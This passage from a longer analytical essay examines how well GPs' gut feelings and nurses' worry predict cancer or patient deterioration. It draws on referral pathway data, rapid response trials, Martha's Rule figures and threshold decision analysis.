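On the Danish questionnaire, GPs also rated how much gut feeling had influenced their decision to refer. Cancer was found in 34% of the 50 patients for whom the GP answered "very much" and 24% of the 182 for whom the GP answered "much". The rates for "some" and "a little" were 15% and 11%, no higher than the 16% among patients for whom gut feeling had played no part. A weak gut feeling apparently added no information about these patients' risk of cancer. Ingeman and colleagues suggest that GPs needed gut feelings less when a patient had clear symptoms, which would explain why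 patients referred without one did not have the lowest risk.

GPs did better when they estimated the risk of cancer as a percentage. Of the patients whose risk they put at 20% or less, 8% had cancer, compared with 50% of those whose risk they put above 80%. The estimates were much too high on average, but they ranked the patients well. Asking GPs on the referral form how likely they think cancer is might therefore be more informative than giving them a box to tick for gut feeling. But a number combines everything the GP knows, so it wouldn't show what the unexplained part of the worry contributes.

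Hindsight may have improved both sets of results. The researchers sent the questionnaires up to two weeks after identifying each patient, and by then some GPs would have known the test results. A GP who has just learned that a patient has cancer may well remember having felt uneasy.

The English pilots provide somewhat better evidence that a GP's suspicion helps predict cancer beyond the recorded symptoms. Before adjustment, clinical suspicion was associated with 1.91 times the odds of cancer. After Chapman and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, fatigue, anaemia and several other factors, the odds ratio was still 1.88 (interval 1.20 to 2.94). The odds ratio for anaemia, by contrast, fell from 2.11 to 1.16. But the adjusted result covers only about half of the patients, because the adjustment included the number of earlier GP consultations, which was missing for 46% of them.

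Doctors rarely recorded a gut feeling with nothing else to support it. In the English pilots, clinical suspicion was the only one of 13 listed features recorded for 124 patients, about 4% of the total. In Denmark, none of the 11 patients without recorded symptoms, findings or abnormal tests had a recorded gut feeling. That may be true by definition, because the researchers counted gut feeling as a clinical finding.

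### What the pathways find

Looking at all referred patients, whatever the reason for referral, the share with cancer varies a lot between pathways:

| Pathway | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sweden's first diagnostic centre | 290 | 22% |
| Two Danish hospitals | 1,278 | 16.2% |
| Oxford's SCAN pathway | 4,823 | 8.8% |
| Five English pilot projects | 2,961 | 8% |
| Guy's Hospital, London | 1,341 | 7.2% |

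The Swedish figure is from *Diagnostic center for primary care patients with nonspecific symptoms and suspected cancer*, and the Guy's figure is from *The effectiveness of the Guy's Rapid Diagnostic Clinic (RDC) in detecting cancer* (Dolly, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The pilots found 241 cancers in 240 patients, and Guy's found 96 in 93 patients.

Dolly and colleagues attribute the higher Danish rate to stricter selection, because Danish patients have scans before the diagnostic centre accepts them. But the 16.2% covers everyone who had the first tests, including the many patients who never went on to a centre, so this selection can't explain it. Of the 490 who did go on, 61 (12.4%) had cancer. The 12.4% is fairer to compare with England, where the first tests also send some patients to other pathways before they reach the clinic, and using it removes almost half of the gap between Denmark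 and Guy's.

These clinics also find conditions other than cancer. At Guy's, 36% of patients had another condition that needed a specialist, such as an infection or an inflamed bowel, while 57% had a mild condition or no physical cause that the doctors could identify. GPs told White and colleagues that an all-clear was useful too. One patient was losing weight because of anxiety, and the GP could concentrate on treating the anxiety once the clinic had ruled out cancer.

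The largest of these studies followed patients on the SCAN pathway from 2017 to 2023. Besides the 8.8% with cancer, 10.9% had another serious disease, according to the University of Oxford's *New study evaluates effectiveness of cancer diagnosis pathway* (2025). In 19.3% of patients, the tests found a clinically significant incidental finding, meaning a problem they weren't looking for that still needed attention. *Diagnosis pathway detects cancer and serious illness in one in five patients* (Newton, 2025) reports that these findings were about as common as cancer and other serious disease combined.

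Some incidental findings are valuable, such as a swollen artery that a surgeon can repair before it bursts. Others, such as a small lung nodule, may never cause harm but still lead to months of repeat scans or a biopsy. So even a gut feeling that only prompts an examination can have consequences that neither the GP nor the patient had in mind. The SCAN figures cover every reason for referral, so they don't show whether patients referred on a gut feeling had more or fewer of these findings than other patients.

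### Why a detection rate can't show that the criterion works

For several reasons, an 8% detection rate doesn't show that the pathways, or the gut feelings that contribute to them, are saving lives.

First, doctors might have found the same cancers without the pathway. A GP could have sent the patient to an ordinary outpatient clinic, ordered a scan directly or used another pathway whose criteria the patient didn't strictly meet. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 241 cancers would have been found by another route, or how much later.

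A high detection rate can also mean that a pathway is too strict. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients and finds 80 cancers, a rate of 8%. If it refused the 500 patients who seemed least worrying, and 15 of them had cancer, it would find 65 cancers in the other 500. The rate would rise to 13%, but 15 people would wait longer for a diagnosis. The Swedish centre's 22% could therefore mean that its GPs choose patients well or that they refer too few.

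Something had worried the GP about every patient in a referral pathway, whether or not the GP reported a gut feeling. Comparing patients with and without the feeling will therefore usually make it look less informative than it is in the consulting room.

A pathway can also find a cancer too late to help the patient. In the English pilots, 144 of the 193 cancers with a known stage (75%) were at stage 3 or 4, when the disease is usually harder to cure. The Oxford researchers saw no shift towards earlier stages on the SCAN pathway. Survival after diagnosis can also increase without patients living any longer. If a patient would have been diagnosed in June and died in December, and the pathway brings the diagnosis forward to March, survival after diagnosis rises from six months to nine even if the patient still dies in December.

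Researchers could test the criterion directly by randomly assigning practices to use either a referral form that lists gut feeling or one that doesn't. They could then compare the numbers of patients who had late-stage cancer, who first learned of their cancer in an emergency department, who died, and who had unnecessary procedures. In 2015, Vedsted and Olesen called for intervention studies of the Danish pathways, including their effect on stage and survival.

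Such a trial would have to be very large, because only patients who meet no other criterion formally need this one to be referred. In the pilots, at most 124 patients were in that position, those with clinical suspicion alone, and Chapman and colleagues give no cancer rate for them. If one in ten had cancer, they would account for roughly 12 of the 241 cancers. GPs in practices without the criterion might also refer such patients under another one, which would further reduce the difference between the groups.

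### Uncertain value and uncertain funding

Evaluators commissioned by NHS England could not say with certainty whether the pathways were cost-effective, according to Pulse's *GPs face loss of referral option for non-specific cancer symptoms* (May 2025). They studied 115 services, which had received 65,000 referrals between January 2021 and March 2024. They found some savings from fewer GP appointments, outpatient visits and emergency attendances, but the extra tests cost more than those savings.

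Higher spending can be good value if it brings earlier diagnoses, but nobody has measured how much earlier they are or what patients gain from them. A GP at one centre told Pulse that each referral cost just over £400. At a cancer rate of 8%, that would be about £5,000 for each patient with cancer, not counting any benefit to people with other diseases or any later costs from incidental findings. Whether this is good value depends on what would have happened to those patients otherwise.

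Integrated care boards, the local bodies that plan and pay for health services in England, now decide on funding, and they are under pressure to cut their own costs. The board in West Hertfordshire had already told the service there that it would not renew it. The service's lead GP, Cemile Maden, said that over 70% of the patients it had found to have cancer had no other suspected-cancer pathway open to them. The board planned to let GPs order CT scans directly instead. That would catch some of the cancers, but Maden warned that GPs would then receive reports of findings such as kidney cysts without a team of specialists to judge whether they mattered.

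Closures have continued since then. In early 2026, NEL Cancer Alliance (2026), which coordinates cancer care in north-east London, reminded GPs that a rapid diagnostic centre run by the hospital group Barts Health was closing. GPs there may again have to fit patients they feel uneasy about into organ-specific pathways.

The UK government published its *National Cancer Plan for England* at about the same time, in February 2026. Its main aim is that by 2035, three in four people with cancer will survive for at least five years. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament added that by March 2029, 80% of patients with an urgent suspected-cancer referral should get a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. Clinics that start without knowing which organ to examine could find this target hard to meet. At Guy's, half of the patients with cancer waited 28 days or more after their first appointment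 for a laboratory to confirm the diagnosis, although patients without cancer may get their answer sooner.

NHS South, Central and West's *Non specific symptoms referrer experience survey* asks GPs which routes they would use if the non-specific symptoms pathways did not exist, so that analysts can estimate what would have happened to the patients. GPs' answers will be guesses about their own behaviour, and some may not want to admit that they would misreport numbers. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing what happens to patients in areas that have closed their clinics with what happens in similar areas that have kept them.

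## Worry as a criterion for calling emergency help in hospital

Many hospitals let ward nurses call a specialist team to the bedside at once solely because they are worried about a patient. The nurses don't have to supply test results, a form or an explanation, as GPs in England usually do before a clinic will see a patient because of a gut feeling.

### How a rapid response system works

Patients on ordinary wards often get worse over several hours before they have a cardiac arrest or need intensive care. A rapid response system is meant to get them help during those hours. Ward staff watch for deterioration and call in a team with intensive care skills.

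Nurses regularly measure vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, and hospital rules set out when they should call emergency help. In some hospitals, they call if any one measurement crosses a limit. In others, they add up points for each abnormal measurement, as in the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) used in the UK, and call if the total is high enough.

Such rules miss some very ill patients. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a 2024 commentary, gives the example of a heart attack patient who needs emergency care but has a NEWS below 5, the usual threshold for an urgent review. Many hospitals therefore let staff call because they are worried. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that nurses use this criterion when other markers don't indicate deterioration.

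A nurse's worry is the clearest case in medicine of a feeling that brings help without a stated reason. The nurse doesn't need an abnormal measurement or a suspected disease to call the team. The worry does little more than escalate the case, because the team examines the patient and then decides whether to change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or leave things as they are. A false alarm mainly takes up some of the team's time, which other patients may also need.

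### The MERIT trial

The best-known test of these teams is MERIT, which Hillman and colleagues published in the *Lancet* in 2005 as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals rather than individual patients. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced a medical emergency team after four months of preparation and training, and 11 carried on as before. The researchers then compared the two groups over six months.

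The criteria for calling the new teams were a threatened airway, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 a minute, a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, a sudden fall in consciousness, and repeated or prolonged seizures. The last criterion covered any other patient staff were seriously worried about.

Staff called for emergency help more often in hospitals that had a team, at 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, which was the main outcome, was only slightly lower with a team, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions compared with 5.9 without one. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.64).

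MERIT can't show whether the worry criterion works, because the hospitals introduced it together with the vital-sign limits, the training and the team itself, and no hospital had the team and the limits without it. The overall result could have been the same whether only the calls based on worry saved lives or only the other calls did.

It isn't a very good test of the whole system either. About four in five of the events in the main outcome involved an unplanned admission to intensive care, which can mean that the team did its job. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell across the two groups of hospitals combined, which made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

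Staff also often failed to call. The team had seen only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. Researchers can find an abnormal pulse or blood pressure in the records much more easily than an unspoken worry. Most of these patients therefore probably had an abnormal measurement the nurse could have cited, but having an objective reason was evidently not enough to make people call.

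### What nurses notice

Douw and colleagues reviewed the research on nurses' worry in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015). They found 37 signs behind the worry and sorted them into ten indicators. Nine of these became a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score:

- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation
- rigors (violent shivering)
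- changes in mental state
- agitation
- pain
- an illness that isn't going as expected
- a patient who reports feeling unwell
- the nurse's own subjective observations

The tenth indicator was a conviction that something was wrong without a rationale for it.

A nurse who notices that a patient is breathing differently has a reason that a doctor could check, even if the breathing rate is still within the limits. The checklist leaves out cases where a nurse is convinced that something is wrong but can't say why, so its accuracy mostly reflects worry that nurses can at least partly explain.

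Nurses in the reviewed studies often described being worried before the patient's vital signs changed. If that is right, the criterion could bring help earlier. But all of this evidence was retrospective, and nurses who have just seen a patient collapse may well remember having been worried even if they weren't.

### Recording the worry first

In 2016 Douw and colleagues published *Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients*, a prospective study of 3,522 surgical patients, of whom 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated would score higher than one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was about 0.86 for a vital-sign score, 0.85 for the worry indicators and 0.91 for the two together.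 So the nurses' observations predicted deterioration about as well as the vital signs did, and added information that the vital signs lacked.

For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, to rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale instead of using a checklist. The nurses gave a rating at the start of the shift, and again if their worry changed. The researchers collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and recorded 169 outcome events. A rating above 2 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a rating above 3 had a ratio of 40.4.

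An outcome event followed about 0.5% of patient-shifts. At that baseline risk, a likelihood ratio of 17.8 gives a probability of about 9%, and one of 40.4 gives about 18%. Even the strongest worry would therefore be a false alarm about four times in five, which is a good rate for a signal that only brings someone to the bedside.

These likelihood ratios are far higher than the two or three typical of GPs' gut feelings about adults. Nurses have the advantage of seeing the patient for hours instead of ten minutes, and they only have to predict the next day. They also know the vital signs, so a high rating for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing counts as a correct worry, even though the blood pressure alone would have justified it. The overall figures therefore don't show how well worry predicts deterioration when the measurements are normal.

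A nurse's worry, like a GP's alarm, can also help bring about the outcome that confirms it, because the doctor the nurse calls may move the patient to intensive care as a precaution.

Nurses' worry sometimes starts with the patient. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a 2023 study of surgical wards, found that a worry checklist could help identify patients with complications, even where wireless sensors tracked vital signs. When patients had complications, nurses were often worried because the patient had reported getting worse. Parents' concern similarly contributes to doctors' gut feelings about children. If the worry starts with the patient or a relative, it makes sense to let them call for help themselves.

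### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bike and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Staff had repeatedly dismissed her parents' concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner later ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

Hospitals in England began introducing Martha's Rule the following year. Patients, families and staff can now call a dedicated number for a rapid review by a different team if they worry that a patient is getting worse and feel that nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

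NHS England's *Martha’s Rule* reports 16,160 calls between September 2024 and May 2026. Of these, 4,986 (31%) concerned acute deterioration, and 2,965 of those (about 18% of all calls) led to a change in treatment. The changes included 664 transfers, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward. Many of the other calls also addressed real problems. Over 4,200 dealt with clinical problems such as delayed medication or tests, and about 4,100 helped to resolve problems with communication or discharge.

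NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls up to March by who made them:

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration, but families still reported more than twice as many of these cases as staff did. If a hospital took calls only from staff, a larger share of the calls would concern acute deterioration, but the hospital would miss most of the patients the rule is meant to find.

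The number of calls per hospital has been fairly low. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites recorded 1,180 calls, an average of five or six each, although some sites had introduced the rule on only a few wards. The monthly total has kept rising and reached a record 1,678 in July, according to Black Country Radio's *Martha's Rule to be extended to A&E departments in England* (2026).

Since June 2025 hospitals have also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. This gives a rough comparison of worry with vital signs, for calls about acute deterioration up to March 2026:

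| What happened after the call | Score would not have triggered a review | Score would have triggered a review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transfer or specialist referral | 254 (14%) | 90 (21%) |
| Different treatment on the same ward | 994 (55%) | 270 (62%) |
| Advice only | 568 (31%) | 79 (18%) |
| Total | 1,816 | 439 |

Patients whose score would not have triggered a review were somewhat less likely to need a change in treatment (69% versus 82%), but they made up about three-quarters of the patients the hospitals transferred. At least some of them would probably have waited longer for help if the hospitals had relied on the score.

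When an early warning score is high, staff usually call for help themselves, so the family has no reason to. The callers are therefore mostly relatives of patients whom the ordinary system has not identified, and their calls don't show that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. The 69% isn't a positive predictive value either, because the table leaves out the two-thirds of calls that did not concern acute deterioration.

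Routinely asking patients also seems to reveal useful worries. Answers to the daily question prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a change in treatment.

NHS England says early evidence suggests that the rule is saving lives. That may well be true, but a change in treatment doesn't always save a life, and the figures have no comparison group. The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* from NIHR, which funds much of England's health research, will examine intensive care admissions and deaths across all the hospitals using the rule.

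Without waiting for those results, the government extended the rule to maternity services in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced only 69 calls in eight months, or just over one per trust per month. This may be because few people there needed the number or because few knew about it.

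### Nurses who don't say it is a feeling

Staff are supposed to use the Martha's Rule number when they feel that colleagues aren't responding to their concerns. Hospital workers used it 1,937 times, which suggests that colleagues don't always respond even when staff are allowed to call for help.

Jones, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, looked at why this happens. They interviewed 27 nurses at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and ten senior nurses and doctors who receive such calls. Experienced nurses trusted their hunches but avoided giving doctors a hunch as their only reason for calling. One said, "You can't say to doctors, 'Oh I feel like something's not quite right'."

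The same nurses had no such hesitation about "clinical concern", even for patients with normal vital signs, because it was part of the hospital's early warning system. One nurse was uneasy about a patient she had seen before and didn't want to wait for a more senior doctor, but the junior doctor disagreed. "I said it's caregiver concern, so I pressed that big old button," she told the researchers. "Intuition" and "clinical concern" could describe the same feeling about the same patient, but only the second was on the chart. Writing worry into the rules therefore gives nurses a phrase they can use when a doctor objects.

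The worry criterion helps junior nurses less. One said that doctors tended to fob off new graduates, and that it sometimes took a senior nurse to get through to them. After a doctor talked down to her, she felt unable to call again and was anxious for the rest of the shift. A more senior nurse said that colleagues who aren't listened to during an emergency call won't make another, because they are "scared of looking foolish or being told off by a doctor".

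A dismissive response can therefore discourage nurses from calling again, even when they would be right to call. The response team might not notice the harm, because it would get fewer calls about patients who turn out to be fine, which looks like an improvement, and would never hear about the worries that nurses kept to themselves.

The doctors complained mostly about calls triggered by fixed numerical limits. One described being "peppered constantly with calls", such as one about a young and healthy patient with a heart rate of 40. Another said he or she ought to see a patient, even when busy, if a nurse expressed concern. At this hospital, at least, doctors seem to have found the fixed limits more of a nuisance than the nurses' worry.

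Nurses also used their judgement to hold off calling for help. Jones and colleagues found 13 cases in which a nurse had deliberately waited or not called at all, although the chart required a call. In one case, a 20-year-old autistic man's systolic blood pressure had fallen to 75. His nurse knew that it had been in the 90s since he arrived, that he had no symptoms and that emergency activity distressed him, so she phoned a doctor on his own team instead. That was probably sensible, and a doctor still heard about it. But when a nurse feels reassured and calls nobody, no doctor checks whether the nurse is right.

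Jones and colleagues want observation charts to have a space for nurses to write down their reasoning. This could make calls harder to dismiss and help others check decisions not to call. It could also do harm if doctors came to expect an entry for every call, because a nurse who was worried but couldn't explain why would again struggle to justify calling.

The study covered one hospital, where the lead researcher worked. She also asked the nurses directly about hunches, so the interviews don't show how often nurses have them or how often they keep quiet about them.

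### The same problem in care homes

Care home staff usually have no emergency team to call, so they phone a GP. Moore, Glogowska and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 care home staff in the UK for *Recognition and management of acute functional decline in older people*. A manager with a nursing background said that nurses have a "sixth sense" that they can't always put into words. But many participants thought that carers without clinical training were best placed to notice a change, because they spent the most time with residents. These carers often had the least standing to act on what they noticed.

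Staff would tell each other that a resident was "a bit off" or "just not right", but they changed their language with doctors. One deputy manager felt she couldn't tell a GP that a resident didn't feel right when there was nothing clinical to support it. GPs do something similar when they leave their own gut feelings out of referral letters to hospital doctors. By the time a carer's worry reaches a specialist, two people may each have replaced it with something that sounds more clinical.

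Some carers reported concerns readily. A senior carer said her manager had told staff to report anything they were unsure about, so that they were "covered" if something went wrong. A manager at another home complained that carers ran for the nurse when somebody cleared their throat. If staff report everything to protect themselves, a report no longer indicates that anyone is particularly worried, and the nurse has less reason to hurry.

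Early warning scores made it easier for carers to be heard. A senior carer said that giving a GP a NEWS of 6 was shorthand for "I also semi know what I'm doing so please listen". But this only works when the score is high, so it doesn't help a carer who is worried about a resident with normal measurements. Some staff also found a normal score reassuring.

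## Why the measured accuracy supports further tests and not a final decision

In most of the accuracy studies, the great majority of alarms were false, yet under referral pathways and hospital calling criteria an alarm is a good enough reason to act. Decision analysis can help show when acting on an alarm makes sense, by weighing the probability of an illness against the consequences of each possible action.

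### Two thresholds with testing in between

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, divide a doctor's options according to how likely the patient is to have a disease. Below a *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. In a 1975 paper, they had worked out a single threshold for cases where no test is available, and suggested using it to analyse "soft" clinical data, of which a gut feeling is an extreme example.

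The single threshold depends on two quantities, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) define in *The threshold model revisited*. The benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when p reaches the treatment threshold:

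treatment threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. In *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, Sox describes a patient with a suspected clot in the lungs whose allergy rules out the definitive scan. Many physicians say they would start blood thinners even if the chance of a clot were only 5% to 10%, which implies they think the drugs help a patient with a clot 9 to 19 times as much as they harm a patient without one.

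A test is worth doing only if its result could move the patient's probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. Sox describes men with typical angina, who have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start drug treatment even at 76%, so neither result would change their decision.

Tests also make mistakes and have costs of their own, including money, discomfort and sometimes danger. If T stands for all of these costs, the two thresholds are as follows, in the form that Böttcher and Felder (2025) use in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*:

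testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] ÷ [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Suppose that H is 1, B is 4, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| Cost of the test (T) | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.4% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 67% |
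| 0.2 | 6.8% | 56% |

A free test that never made mistakes would be worth doing at any probability of disease. If a test does make mistakes, nearly all positive results are false when the disease is very rare, and many negative results are false when the disease is very likely, so the doctor is better off not testing at either extreme. The more expensive the test, the narrower the range of probabilities at which it is worth doing.

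The formulas treat every test result as a yes or no. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a number, so the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so the true range is probably somewhat wider than the one in the table.

Djulbegovic and colleagues use a different formula when doctors define the condition as the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot in someone who has already had one. They divide the risk of harm from treatment by the share of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents half of the clots, it is worth giving to patients whose risk of a clot is above 4%. This formula usually fits nurses' worry on a ward better, because that worry predicts a collapse or a transfer to intensive care, not a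 particular disease.

### The cancer figures as a verdict and as a trigger

Suppose 10,000 patients see their GPs with symptoms, and 1.5% of them have cancer. With the sensitivity and specificity that Yao and colleagues pooled, the GPs feel alarm about 60 of the 150 patients with cancer and about 1,478 of the others. Everyone who caused alarm then has a second test, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%:

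| Patients | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 150 | 9,850 | 1.5% |
| No alarm | 90 | 8,372 | 1.1% |
| Alarm | 60 | 1,478 | 3.9% |
| Alarm, then a negative test | 6 | 1,404 | 0.4% |
| Alarm, then a positive test | 54 | 74 | 42% |

If the doctors started treatment on the alarm alone, they would treat 1,478 people for a cancer they did not have and 60 who did have it. With the invented values above, the total benefit would be 60 × 4 = 240 and the total harm 1,478, so treating nobody would be better. The alarm alone could justify treatment only if the benefit to each patient with cancer were at least about 25 times the harm to each patient without it.

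If doctors give the second test only to patients who cause alarm, they find 54 cancers and get 74 false positives. The test misses six of the cancers that caused alarm but removes 95% of the false alarms. If each test counts as a loss of 0.05, the benefit is 216, the harm from false positives is 74 and the loss from testing is 77, which leaves a net gain of 65. Testing all 10,000 patients would find 135 cancers, but the false positives and the tests would turn the gain into a net loss of about 450. In this example, testing is worthwhile only because the alarm selects the patients.

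A 42% chance of cancer would still be far too low to justify chemotherapy, so a biopsy would usually come next. The doctor could then repeat the calculation with new numbers.

Böttcher and Felder show that when patients are treated only if both tests are positive, the order of the tests affects the cost of testing but not who gets treated. If the alarm comes first, 1,538 patients need the other test instead of 10,000.

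All of this assumes that the second test is as accurate in patients who caused alarm as in those who didn't. According to Sox, researchers seldom check this. A harmless illness that makes a patient look unwell might also produce a suspicious scan. If the second test's specificity were only 85% among the false alarms, there would be 222 false positives instead of 74, and the chance of cancer after a positive test would be 20% instead of 42%. The second test can also be more accurate in patients who caused alarm, since a cancer that visibly changes the patient may be larger and easier to find.

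### Four premises

The case for using alarm to start an examination, and for nothing more, has four premises:

1. Alarm raises the probability of disease into the range where testing is better than doing nothing or treating at once.
2. A test costs little compared with a missed case.
3. The next stage brings information that the worried doctor did not already have.
4. Patients who cause no alarm may still be ill, so doctors should not treat the absence of alarm as a negative test.

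Yao and colleagues support the "continued and expanded use" of gut feeling in referral pathways, where it prompts further assessment. Treating the feeling as a final decision would leave no room for that assessment. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* extends the threshold approach to include intuition. In this model, a doctor who decides by intuition alone never prefers a test to treatment, because such a doctor sees each choice as a plain yes or no.

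But any of the four premises can be false in a particular clinic.

### Rare disease and expensive tests

At the Danish cohort's prevalence of 0.7%, an alarm raises the probability of cancer to only about 1.8%, below both the 2.7% in the example and NICE's 3% threshold.

This rules out an expensive test more clearly than a cheap one. NICE chose 3% after weighing the expense and clinical drawbacks of investigating more people, and did not apply it to tests that GPs can routinely order, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. That fits the formula, in which the threshold is lower for tests with less expense and fewer drawbacks. If a patient's risk is only 1.8% even after the GP's alarm is taken into account, the GP may therefore still have good reason to order a blood test, though not a colonoscopy.

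A cheap test can lead to expensive ones, particularly if it turns up an incidental finding. A full-time GP in England who felt alarm in 15% of appointments would have roughly 900 to 1,200 alarms a year, and no specialist clinic could see that many patients from each GP. The real number should be lower because many appointments are routine, but most alarms would still have to end with a closer examination, a colleague's opinion or a simple test.

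When a clinic is full, each extra referral also makes someone else wait. The cost of the test should include that delay, which grows when other clinics close. If the cost in the example rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the testing threshold would be 6.8%, and an alarm that raised the probability to 3.9% would no longer justify a test. The same gut feeling could therefore justify a scan in one town but not in another where waits are longer.

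People also disagree about the values of B and H. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies. Treatment thresholds calculated from benefits and harms were generally around a 2% to 3% probability of TB, but doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that clinicians mind a death from unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. In a study from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

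This disagreement also affects which tests are worth doing. If a doctor needs to be 50% sure before treating, the second test in the cancer example is worth doing only if a further test, such as a biopsy, can follow, because even a positive result raises the probability only to 42%.

### A reviewer who never saw the patient

Suppose a GP is worried because a patient has started to speak more slowly and sit differently, but every blood test is normal. A specialist who reads only the referral letter sees the normal results and declines the referral. The specialist has reviewed only the results that had already reassured the GP and has never seen the changes that caused the worry, so the decision is not a true second opinion.

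Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite a Norwegian interview study in which GPs recalled specialists rejecting referrals based on gut feelings for lack of clinical evidence, and the patients later turned out to have cancer. These recollections don't show how often this happens. Computer models that predict cancer risk may also miss the reasons for a GP's concern, because researchers build them from coded records and leave out the free text where a GP might have described the patient's appearance. The review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues also mentions a proposal that GPs use such models to "legitimise" referrals based on gut feelings. That can only work when a known symptom or risk factor caused the feeling.

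Telling the reviewer about the alarm creates the opposite problem. Sox warns that when someone interpreting one test knows the result of another, the two results are more likely to agree. A radiologist who reads that an experienced GP is very worried may be more likely to call a faint shadow suspicious. A specialist could partly avoid this by examining the patient and writing down an opinion before reading the GP's, then phoning the GP if they disagree. This would take more time than reading a letter. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also become less careful, as can people who review AI output.

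A normal result can also be less reassuring than it seems. Sox notes that tests may be less sensitive in the early stages of a disease. If the second test found only 60% of the 60 cancers that had caused alarm, it would miss 24. Patients with an alarm and a negative test would then have a 1.7% chance of cancer, slightly higher than the average patient's chance before gut feeling is taken into account. The GP would need to see them again, particularly if the worry persisted.

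### When no alarm looks like an all-clear

Sox observes that doctors are unlikely to refer patients whose first test was negative, because they take the result as evidence against the disease. The same could easily happen with gut feelings. If a referral form has a box for recording a doctor's alarm, readers may take an empty box to mean that the doctor felt reassured, although Friedemann Smith and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a doctor who feels no alarm feels reassured.

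In the cancer example, the absence of alarm lowers the risk only from 1.5% to 1.1%. Suppose symptoms alone would have led doctors to test 40 of the 90 cancer patients who caused no alarm, and these tests would have found 36 of the cancers. If doctors skipped half of these tests because they felt no alarm, they would miss 18 cancers, which would cancel out a third of the 54 they found through alarm.

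A doctor's sense of alarm should count only in favour of testing. Alarm, symptoms or an abnormal blood result should each be enough to get a patient tested, but treatment should still require the later tests to be positive. One of the Dutch GPs in the discussion groups already followed a similar rule.

### When to pause first

A review helps only if it finishes before the harm happens. For a possible cancer, a few days' delay usually makes little difference, and there is often nothing to pause. But when a doctor feels uneasy about a patient who is about to go home, or about an operation due to start in ten minutes, the harm may happen before anyone has looked into the concern.

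*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the threshold approach to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. The approach also extends to a temporary hold, where the harm of acting wrongly is an unnecessary delay and the benefit is the damage that the delay prevents.

Consider 1,000 invented cases in which someone feels uneasy about an action, such as sending a patient home, and is right in 40 of them. Going ahead in one of those 40 cases costs 100 units. Cancelling a safe action costs 10, and delaying one costs 1. The review stops 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly cancels 5% of the safe ones. The total costs are:

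| Response to the unease | Harm comes before the review ends | Harm comes later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancel the action for good | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Go ahead while the review takes place | 4,000 | 880 |
| Pause until the review ends | 1,840 | 1,840 |

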